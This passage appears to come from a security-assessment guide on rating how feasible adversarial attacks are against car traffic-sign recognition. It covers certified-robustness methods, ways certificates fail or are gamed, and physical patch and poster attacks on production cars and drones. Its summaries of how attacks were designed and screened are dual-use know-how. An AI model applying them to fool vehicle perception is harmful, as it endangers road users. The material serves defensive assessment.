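| **Total** | **18 (medium)** | **12 (high)** | |

The attack feasibility rating is high again. Adversarial training still makes the attack harder, adding 4 points to the undefended network's total, but a medium rating would require adding 6. The supplier would miss the carmaker's target of TAF 1. If the analyst regards a rented server as standard equipment, the equipment score drops to 0 and the total returns to 8, the same as for the undefended network.

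The rating depends on what the team recorded. If the work had taken two weeks, elapsed time would score 4, the total would be 15 and the rating would stay medium. The same would happen if the team had needed an expert to redesign the code. If the team had reported only that the patch worked, the analyst could not tell these cases apart.

The total of 12 applies to an attacker who can choose the junction, not to one who has a single chance at a particular car. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. That success rate is enough for an attacker who can test patches on a second-hand camera and pick a suitable sign.

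A failed test could have supported the medium rating only if the team had tried hard enough. Raising any one factor by one level would leave the rating high, so a medium rating implies that an attacker would still fail after any one of these improvements. To check this, the carmaker could use five teams, giving one a month to work, another an expert, another the confidential training details, another a better server and another more time at the sign. If all five failed, the analyst could defend a medium rating until the next test was due.

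## What a certified radius can support

Even a thorough adaptive test supports a rating only until someone finds a better attack. A certificate is a proof, so a better attack can't overturn it. It would earn credit even under a policy that requires proof. But most published certificates cover changes far smaller than a sticker on a road sign.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate guarantees that the model's answer for one image stays the same within the certified radius, but not that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every image, which makes it useless even though every image gets a certificate.

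Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate of at least a stated radius. Calculating it requires the correct label for each image, which the tester has for a test set but not for a sign that a car meets on the road.

### Randomized smoothing step by step

The best-known method is randomized smoothing, which can turn almost any image classifier into one with certificates. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the radius formula that most later work uses. Their procedure has four steps:

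1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify 100 copies to find the most common label, then classify another 100,000 to measure that label's share of the votes.
3. Calculate a lower bound p, chosen so that the label's true share is at least p with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the label with the radius below. Otherwise, abstain.

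R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose σ is 0.25 and 98,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label "stop sign". The lower bound is 97.9% and the L2 radius is 0.51. If only 80,000 copies get that label, the radius drops to 0.21. Even if all of them do, the radius is only 0.95, because a finite sample can't show that the true share is 100%.

The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes from this shift. For that classifier, a change of L2 size d reduces the vote share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is smaller than R. The formula does not depend on the attacker's skill, time or knowledge of the network.

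The 99.9% confidence means each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (*LipNeXt*, 2026) consider even this rate unacceptable for security-critical uses. The objection seems minor for a feasibility rating, since far more images have no certificate than have a wrong one.

Abstention, where the system gives no answer, is a bigger problem. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay inside the radius and still make the system abstain often by pushing the vote close to a tie. If a car ignores a sign it can't classify, the attacker achieves the same result as with a wrong label. An analyst should therefore check whether the attack in the threat scenario would succeed if the system gave no answer.

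### Deterministic verification

Other methods give certificates without statistical uncertainty. Exact solvers determine whether any harmful change exists within a given radius of a given image, but in 2019 they worked only on fairly small networks.

Interval bound propagation is faster. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take under attack and calculates the resulting range for each part of the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other label, no attack within the budget can change the answer. The ranges tend to widen at every layer, so the method often fails to certify images that are robust.

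Another approach limits how fast the network's output can change. A network has a Lipschitz constant of K if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K × d. If a two-class network has K = 1 for L2 distance and its output is 0.5 above the decision threshold, no change with an L2 size below 0.5 can alter the answer. Computing this radius takes one run of the network instead of 100,000, but the developer must keep K small when building the network, which usually reduces accuracy.

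### Certified accuracy and computing cost

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) improved smoothing in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a type of network normally used to generate images, before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The table compares their ImageNet results with those of PixelDP, an early smoothing method with a weaker proof, and the Lipschitz network by Hu and colleagues. Clean accuracy, shown in brackets, varies because researchers choose different settings for different radii.

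| Method | L2 radius 0.5 | L2 radius 1.0 | L2 radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (2019) | 16% (33%) | – | – |
| Randomized smoothing (2019) | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model (2022) | 71% (83%) | 54% (77%) | 13% (60%) |
| Lipschitz network (2026) | – | 22% (41%) | – |

The diffusion method brought large gains at small radii but hardly any at a radius of 3.0. Other smoothing methods do better at that radius, and the best one Carlini and colleagues list, from 2021, reached 23%. The two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network does better at the very small radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), where its certified accuracy is 41%.

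Recent smoothing research still uses the 2022 method as a baseline. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports significant gains from making the classifier more tolerant of flaws left by the cleaning step. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes a variant that has higher robust accuracy than the 2022 method at high noise levels.

Defences with a proof of robustness are less accurate than defences that have only withstood attacks. On CIFAR-10, the leading adversarially trained model keeps 85.0% accuracy under a standard attack with an L2 budget of 0.5, while the best certified accuracy that Carlini and colleagues report at that radius is 65.5%. However, no future attack can reduce the certified figure, provided the implementation is correct.

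Certificates are also slow to compute. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet picture, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.5 kilometres. A prediction from 100 noisy copies took only 0.15 seconds, but 100 copies can't support a radius above 0.38 at the same noise level and confidence. The diffusion method ran 10,000 copies of each picture through two networks with a combined 857 million parameters.

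Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4. They run the network once, treat it as roughly linear near the image, and sample from the resulting simpler distribution. They state that the formal guarantee still holds. However, their confidence bound covers the sampling but not the linear approximation, so an assessor should ask for a separate bound on the approximation error.

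### How small a certified change is

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes all of them by the same amount c, the L2 size of the change is c × √150,528, or about 388c. A radius of 0.5 therefore allows c to be at most about 0.0013. An ordinary digital image has 255 brightness steps, so this is about a third of one step.

Now suppose someone attaches a patch that covers 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the picture, and changes each of its 7,500 values by half the full range. The L2 size is

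√(7,500 × 0.5²) ≈ 43

which is 87 times the certified radius. With changes that strong, a radius of 0.5 would cover a single colour value in a single pixel. The certificate therefore says nothing about the patch, which may or may not fool the network.

Better smoothing can't raise the certified radius to 43. With 100,000 noisy copies of the image, the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A radius of 43 would need a σ of about 11, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and no classifier could recognise a sign through that much noise.

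The same arithmetic limits which inputs a test-set certificate covers. If the light changes and every value in the photograph rises by one brightness step, the L2 distance is 1.5, three times the radius. A certificate for one photograph of a stop sign therefore doesn't extend to a photograph of the same sign taken a moment later. Certified accuracy on test photographs estimates how often new photographs would have a certificate, but it can't guarantee that any particular one does.

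A certified radius may also use a different distance measure from the attack budget. The RobustBench budget for ImageNet, an L-infinity distance of 4/255, allows perturbations with an L2 size of up to 6.1, so a certified L2 radius of 0.5 covers only a small part of it. Cullen and colleagues warn that such mismatches can create an unfounded sense of security.

### Certificates for patches

Some certificates cover attacks more like a sticker, where the attacker may change the pixels inside one patch as much as they like but none outside it. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes two kinds. Certified recovery guarantees the original label despite the patch, while certified detection guarantees only a warning, which often forces the system to use its fallback.

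Voting is one way to achieve recovery. Suppose a classifier labels a picture using only a vertical band 20 pixels wide, and votes once for each of 224 band positions. A patch 50 pixels wide can touch at most 50 + 20 − 1 = 69 of the bands. If "stop sign" gets 190 votes and the runner-up gets 20, the attacker can move at most 69 votes from "stop sign" to the runner-up, which leaves 121 against 89, so the answer stays the same whatever is printed on the patch.

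Newer methods mask parts of the picture, arranging the masks so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. *CertMask* (2025) reports better clean and certified accuracy than earlier patch defences, with computation that grows only linearly. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works.

These proofs depend on an assumed patch size. *CertMask* leaves unknown patch sizes to future work, although the attacker chooses the size. A certificate for one patch also doesn't cover several stickers spread over a sign, like those Eykholt and colleagues used. Patch size in the camera image also changes with distance, since a sticker takes up about four times as much of the image when a car halves its distance to the sign.

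Developers compute certificates on unpatched test pictures, but the picture from a car's camera may already contain a patch, and the car has no clean picture of the sign to use instead. According to *MRCert* (2026), a certificate can still help. If the camera's picture has a recovery certificate, its label can't change when someone replaces the contents of any one patch. The clean picture is one such replacement, so it must have the same label. *MRCert* reports that existing defences either can't provide this certificate for patched pictures or are less accurate on clean ones.

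### Wrong answers with valid certificates

The same reasoning fails if the attacker makes a change larger than the certified radius. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) exploits this with the Shadow Attack, which makes large but smooth changes to a picture's brightness. These changes look natural to people, although their L2 size is well above the certified radius. The attack searches for a picture that the model consistently misclassifies, even when noise is added, so that the wrong label receives a certificate.

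With randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10, attacked pictures had a larger average certified radius than untouched ones at all four noise levels, for example 0.65 compared with 0.47. On ImageNet, the average radius for attacked pictures was about the same as for untouched ones at the lowest noise level and clearly smaller at the two higher levels. Among networks trained with a form of interval bound propagation, the larger ones certified the correct label for 29% of untouched pictures on average and a wrong label for 33% of attacked ones, with a budget of 8/255.

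An attacked picture can receive a certificate for its wrong label. The certificate is mathematically true, since no small change to the picture would alter that label, but it misleads anyone who takes it as a sign that the picture is genuine. If a car skipped its map check whenever the sign reading had a large certified radius, certification would give attackers a new way to get a false reading accepted.

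Certificates can also help an attacker directly. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used them to find better adversarial examples, since an attacker need not search inside a certified radius. A supplier can prevent this by keeping the radii private. In their later paper, Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information for someone running a model. That conclusion is too pessimistic when something else limits the size of the attacker's change, but otherwise it is a fair warning.

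### Errors in the implementation

The proofs behind a certified radius assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples that rounding had left just inside the certified radius. Against a neural network for handwritten digits, they succeeded on up to 15% of attempts when they measured the size of the change with ordinary rounded arithmetic, and less often when they measured it strictly. Many of these violations are tiny, sometimes in the 13th decimal place, and would not affect a rating. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius isn't a reliable fix, so they recommend arithmetic that tracks rounding errors.

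Deliberate abuse is more worrying. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a function that uses rounding to recognise noisy copies of a particular input. Smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around that input, although an adversarial example lay about 0.8 away. They used the same method to build a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 known test images, all of which had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest supplier could use this to pass an audit. Their corrected procedure adds almost no overhead for images, and on ordinary classifiers it gave nearly the same certificates as the usual one. An auditor could also use test images that the supplier has never seen.

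Deterministic verifiers have a related weakness. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) observe that verifiers analyse the network as a mathematical function, but its output also depends on the precision and order of the calculations on the hardware that runs it. They built networks that detect a particular environment and behave differently in it, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. A certificate computed on a supplier's workstation is therefore weaker evidence of how the network will behave on the chip in the car, especially if the analyst has reason to distrust whoever built the network.

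### When a certificate changes the rating

Inside a valid radius, a certificate removes an attack path instead of making it harder. No amount of time, expertise or equipment will help the attacker, so the analyst has no reason to add points for any of the five factors. The analyst can rate the path "very low" directly and give the proof as the reason. Outside the radius, the certificate adds no points. A larger radius doesn't justify adding some points either, because an attacker can often make a change of size 1.0 with the same computer and code as one of size 0.5.

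A certified radius can support a "very low" rating only if something stops the attacker from making a change larger than that radius. Someone who can write altered pixel values into a car's image stream can replace the whole picture. That attack path is usually rated very low anyway because of the access it requires, so the certificate doesn't change the rating.

Suppose an attacker can disturb a car's camera cable only with radio interference from outside the car, and measurements show that the cable's shielding keeps the resulting change to the image below 0.1 in L2 norm. The car uses a Lipschitz network, which calculates a certified radius for every image. If the radius is below 0.1, the car ignores the reading and relies on its map. The attack path "interference makes the network misread a sign" then deserves a very low feasibility rating, provided the supplier has checked the calculation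 on the car's own chip. Without the fallback to the map, the attacker could wait for an image whose radius is below 0.1.

The same conditions lead to different ratings for other paths:

| Attack path | Certificate | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Interference that physics limits to less than the radius | L2, checked for every picture, with a safe fallback | Very low |
| Altered pixel values with no limit on their size | L2 | No change |
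| Sticker on a sign | L2 | No change |
| Sticker no larger than the assumed patch | Patch recovery, for every relevant view of the sign | Very low |
| The same sticker, where the attacker can choose the sign | Patch recovery, for 60% of test scenes | No change, apart from any time needed to find an unprotected scene |
| Any change that makes the system abstain | Covers wrong labels only | No change if a missing answer is enough for the attacker |

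The sticker attack on the undefended sign classifier scored 8 points. An L2 certificate would leave that score unchanged unless a patch test showed that smoothing makes patches harder to design. A patch certificate for 60% of scenes might force the attacker to spend up to a month looking for a suitable junction. That would raise the score to 11, which is still high feasibility.

Even a patch certificate that held at every junction would cover only stickers up to the assumed size, and the analyst would have to rate larger ones separately. As the assumed size grows, the remaining attacks become more like covering the whole sign, which requires no knowledge of neural networks and can deceive a human driver too. The rating for the threat scenario would then stay high, and the supplier could no longer reduce it by improving the network.

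## Physical tests and tests on commercial systems

Most certificates do not cover stickers, so an analyst rating a sticker attack needs evidence from printed patches and real cameras. The published results look contradictory, because one team struggled to make a known attack work in its laboratory while others have repeatedly succeeded against production cars.

### Rebuilding a published attack

In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked how feasible a published attack is for people who did not invent it. They chose GRAPHITE, which designs patches for traffic signs, because they considered it the most advanced framework with adequate documentation and code.

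The two criteria were reproducibility and applicability. An attack is reproducible if someone can rebuild it from the paper and code and get similar results. It is applicable if it would work for a malicious person in surroundings they do not control, where the printing, placement, light and camera angle all vary.

GRAPHITE optimises a patch over 100 random changes in viewpoint and lighting, then cuts away the parts that matter least. Its score, called "EoT robustness" (for expectation over transformation), is the share of changed images on which the patch works. The word refers to the robustness of the attack, not of the model, so a high score is bad for the car. Hamon and Junklewitz wrote their own version of the white-box attack and ran it on ten types of German road sign:

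| Version and test images | Average success of the attack |
|---|---|
| Published result | 77.5% |
| Own version, same kinds of image change | 75.4% |
| Own version, unchanged images | 68.4% |
| Own version, different kinds of image change | 55.0% |

Researchers who reproduced the attack almost matched its published figure, but only under the published conditions. They suspect that the attack is overfitted to the image changes used to design it.

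To test applicability, they simulated errors in printing and placing the patch as well as changes in the scene. Brighter images alone reduced the score from 0.70 to 0.35, and a change of perspective alone reduced it to 0.23. The score fell to 0.07 when they combined a slightly rotated patch, shifted colours, more brightness and saturation, and a changed perspective.

Results varied widely around these averages, mainly because of which sign the attacker altered and which sign the network was meant to report instead. In the hardest setting, the average was 0.07 and the standard deviation was 0.17. One pair of signs in seven at 0.48 and all the others at zero, for example, would give about those figures.

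Finally, they printed patches on ordinary A4 paper, put them on a real stop sign in the laboratory and photographed it. Lighting made little difference, but a small change in camera angle could determine whether the attack worked. They intended this as a qualitative trial and reported no success rate.

Hamon and Junklewitz had expertise in both AI and cybersecurity, but in the limited time available they did not develop a stable process for making robust physical patches. The paper they worked from left out settings, the code had faults they had to fix, and printing and placing the patches introduced errors that publications rarely describe. They conclude that such difficulties would realistically lower the threat assessment. They also point out that someone might achieve an effect similar to that of the patches by altering a sign at random.

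The trouble with the code affects two effort factors, expertise and time. The undefended sign classifier scored 3 points for expertise on the assumption that published code works with minor adjustments. Rebuilding an attack from a paper takes an expert (6 points). If the work also took up to a month (4 points) instead of a week (1 point), the total would rise from 8 to 14, just enough for a medium rating.

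The month is a guess, however, because Hamon and Junklewitz do not report their hours. Some of the obstacles they faced were also temporary, because the next team can start from the code that Hamon and Junklewitz published, and AI agents can now do part of this work.

The remark about random alterations should not lower the threat scenario's rating. If a few random marks work as well as a computed patch, attackers have less reason to compute one, but they can cause a sign to be misread more easily.

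### Drive-by tests of production cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) describe what they believe was the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. They worked at Harman, a car electronics supplier, and had no access to the network in the car they attacked. They designed altered speed-limit signs using their own classifier and at first expected fewer than 5% to work on the car.

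To avoid printing hundreds of useless signs, the team showed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television screen, photographed them from various angles and distances, and ran the photographs through a different classifier. About 100 candidates fooled it from more than 90% of the viewpoints. The team chose some of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert. Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. The 40% includes signs that made the recognition system freeze for about a minute.

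The 40% shows that an attacker can find reliable signs without knowing anything about the product's network, but because of the screening, it does not estimate how often an arbitrary adversarial sign works. The search also took little computing time. Morgulis and colleagues mention one to four minutes per image for this type of attack, so 1,500 images would take 25 to 100 hours on one machine, which is less than a week.

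Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested more cars and had far less success. They borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the cars are among these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from the network and designed each on two public surrogate models, giving six attacks per type of sign. They drove past every printed sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

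| Car and sign | Attacks that worked | Does the car store signs it has recognised? |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, whereas the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other models. But both successful attacks worked on all three runs. One of them had the lowest reported transfer rate of the three methods, 18.9%, while the method with the highest, 89.8%, failed on every car. The published transfer rates therefore did not help predict which attack would fool a product.

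Three runs are few, since an attack that works half the time will fail all three in one case out of eight. However, none of the 30 combinations gave a mixed result, which suggests that most of these attacks work either nearly always or hardly ever on a given car. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate seems too high, because it counts all sales of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four of those brands.

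### A car that stores the signs it has seen

Part of the explanation may be a product feature that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. They showed a sign to a parked car for one second, hid the sign, waited up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they had passed the spot.

In such a car, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the system could recognise the sign. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once. Suppose the approach to a sign contains five such moments and an attack has an independent 50% chance at each. The chances for the whole drive are

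hiding: 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

false sign: 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

A test that scored images separately would report 50% for both. When Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to printed stop signs and six academic models, the average success rate of the hiding attacks dropped from 39.1% per image to 12.6% per drive. The calculation treats the moments as independent, and correlated errors would make the success rate per drive higher than 12.6%.

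Stored signs also cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car that does not store signs resisted all six attacks, and the only car that any attack fooled does store them.

The prediction that false signs are easier has since held up on real cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that look like graffiti or advertising but that a network detects as a road sign. They optimised the posters on a public detector, printed them 60 centimetres wide and drove two production cars past them ten times in each scenario. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign that did not exist.

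These drives all took place on a sunny afternoon. In separate tests with a camera and an academic detector, a false stop sign worked in 85% of video frames in sunshine and 48% at night. By the reasoning above, 48% may be enough for an attack on a car that stores what it has recognised.

### From a misread sign to a wrong manoeuvre

The tests on production cars measured which sign the system recognised, not whether the car then braked or drove through a junction. An error in one component may have no effect on the vehicle, because other software tracks objects over time, compares them with a map and plans the braking.

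Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, compared how well attacks fooled stop sign detectors with how they affected a simulated car. They filmed printed attacks outdoors, recorded how often four detectors missed the sign at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulation of a car with tracking, planning and control software. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2% against its detector, but none of the attacks made the simulated car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

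Most of the 71.2% had little to do with the attack. The figure is an average over nine distance bands up to 45 metres, and beyond 20 metres this detector recognised none of the unaltered signs either. Its average miss rate for unaltered signs over the same bands was about 66%. Between 5 and 15 metres, it still recognised the attacked sign in 76% to 90% of frames. An analyst should therefore compare a physical success rate with the same measurement taken without the attack.

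The team then redesigned the attacks around the car. The new attacks focused on the distances at which the car must still detect the sign to stop in time, and matched the sizes at which a sign appears to a moving camera. The share of runs in which the car passed the stop line rose by around 70 percentage points on average, and in one case from 0% to 100%. With gentler braking, one of the original attacks also caused violations, in 20% or 50% of runs depending on the tracking software's settings. The initial result of zero violations was therefore specific to the attacks and configuration tested, and an attacker who understood braking distances could overcome it.

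In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) tested a self-driving research car on a closed site. They placed printed patches under traffic lights to make a red light look green, and they had full access to the detector. Fooling the whole system was much harder than fooling a single network. The software discarded lights that did not match its map, and when two lights applied to the same lane, the unattacked one took precedence. Under a clear sky, the patches only slightly reduced the system's confidence.

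Under cloudy skies, some patches worked, but inconsistently. When they did, the car drove towards the red light without slowing down. Closer to the light, it alternated between detecting red and green, and between driving steadily and braking fully. At less than 2 metres it always recognised the red light, but by then it could stop only beyond the line, inside the junction. Counting the attack as failed because of this final recognition would have left the danger out of the test result.

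A low score against separate models can also underestimate the effect on a product. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes umbrellas with a printed pattern that draws a person-following camera drone too close. The best pattern scored only 18.2% on average when transferred between academic tracking models, but that score covered a range of success thresholds, some much stricter than a crash requires. The same pattern made two small commercial drones crash in 60% and 80% of ten flights each, and brought a third within range of a net gun in 60%. None of the other printed umbrellas worked on all three drones.

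Because of results like these, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for closed-loop tests on hardware, in which the vehicle's reaction changes what its camera captures next. For a TARA, the test needed depends on how the threat scenario is worded. A dashboard test is enough for "the car displays a false speed limit", but for "the car fails to stop" the analyst needs evidence about the car's movement.

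### Which effort factors physical tests inform

Physical tests can fill several of the gaps that digital tests leave in an effort rating:

| Factor | What a physical test can show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | How long people spend printing, placing and trying out patches | Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car for 14 signs |
| Specialist expertise | Whether published methods still work after printing | Hamon and Junklewitz had to repair code and found no stable process |
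| Knowledge of the item | Whether a pattern designed on public models fools the product | The posters by Ma and colleagues fooled two production cars |
| Window of opportunity | How big the object is, where it has to be and in what weather | Pavlitska and colleagues got the best results with patches 80 centimetres wide, under cloud |
| Equipment | What the attacker has to buy or rent | The *FlyTrap* umbrellas came from an online printing service |

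Evidence about the knowledge an attacker needs may be the most valuable, because a digital white-box test can't provide it. The undefended sign classifier scored 3 points for knowledge of the supplier's restricted integration notes. If a pattern made with a public model fools the product without those notes, that score drops to 0.

A physical test can also change the window of opportunity by revealing a different way to deliver the attack. A sticker has to go on an existing sign, but Ma and colleagues suggest putting their posters on billboards, clothing or the back of a vehicle. An attacker with a poster on their own van would not need to touch any road sign. If the test took place on a closed site, the analyst still has to judge how soon someone would intervene.

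*The Outline of Deception* (2025) used printed signs that fit on A4 paper, and the attack success rate fell with distance. Real signs are much larger, so an analyst should not treat the distance at which the prints failed as the limit for a full-sized attack.

### Low physical success rates and the attacker's choices

For the manufacturer of C2, the relevant result of the commercial study is that two patterns hid a stop sign on every run. The attack probably took an expert (6) up to a month (4), with public information (0), easy access (1) and standard equipment (0). The total is 11, so the feasibility of hiding the sign from the recognition system is high. The study's average of 6.67% does not describe any of the four cars, and averaging in the 28 failures would make C2 look safer because other cars, signs and patterns gave different results.

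For C1, six failed attacks show that six ready-made patterns do not work. These failures add no points by themselves, because an attacker could design more patterns, as Morgulis and colleagues did, or create a false sign instead of hiding a real one.

An attacker can easily try again in these cases by renting the same model of car, testing patterns on private ground and taking only a successful one to the junction. If 40% of screened signs work, as in the 2019 test, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of five printed signs works is 92%. The score of 0.07 in the Joint Research Centre's hardest test is similarly weak evidence for a low rating if the attacker can choose the pair of signs and wait for suitable light.

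A low success rate should count for more in the single-drive scenario, especially if the attacker cannot practice on a car with the same software version.

To justify a lower rating, a carmaker needs a documented test in which the attack failed despite serious effort. An expert team might spend a month designing and screening patterns for C1, try both hidden and false signs on the moving car, and have no success. If an attacker would need longer than that month, elapsed time would rise from 4 points to 17 and the total from 11 to 24, which would change the rating from high to low. One team's failure is weak evidence for skipping the medium rating. A medium rating, subject to revision after the next test, would be easier to defend.
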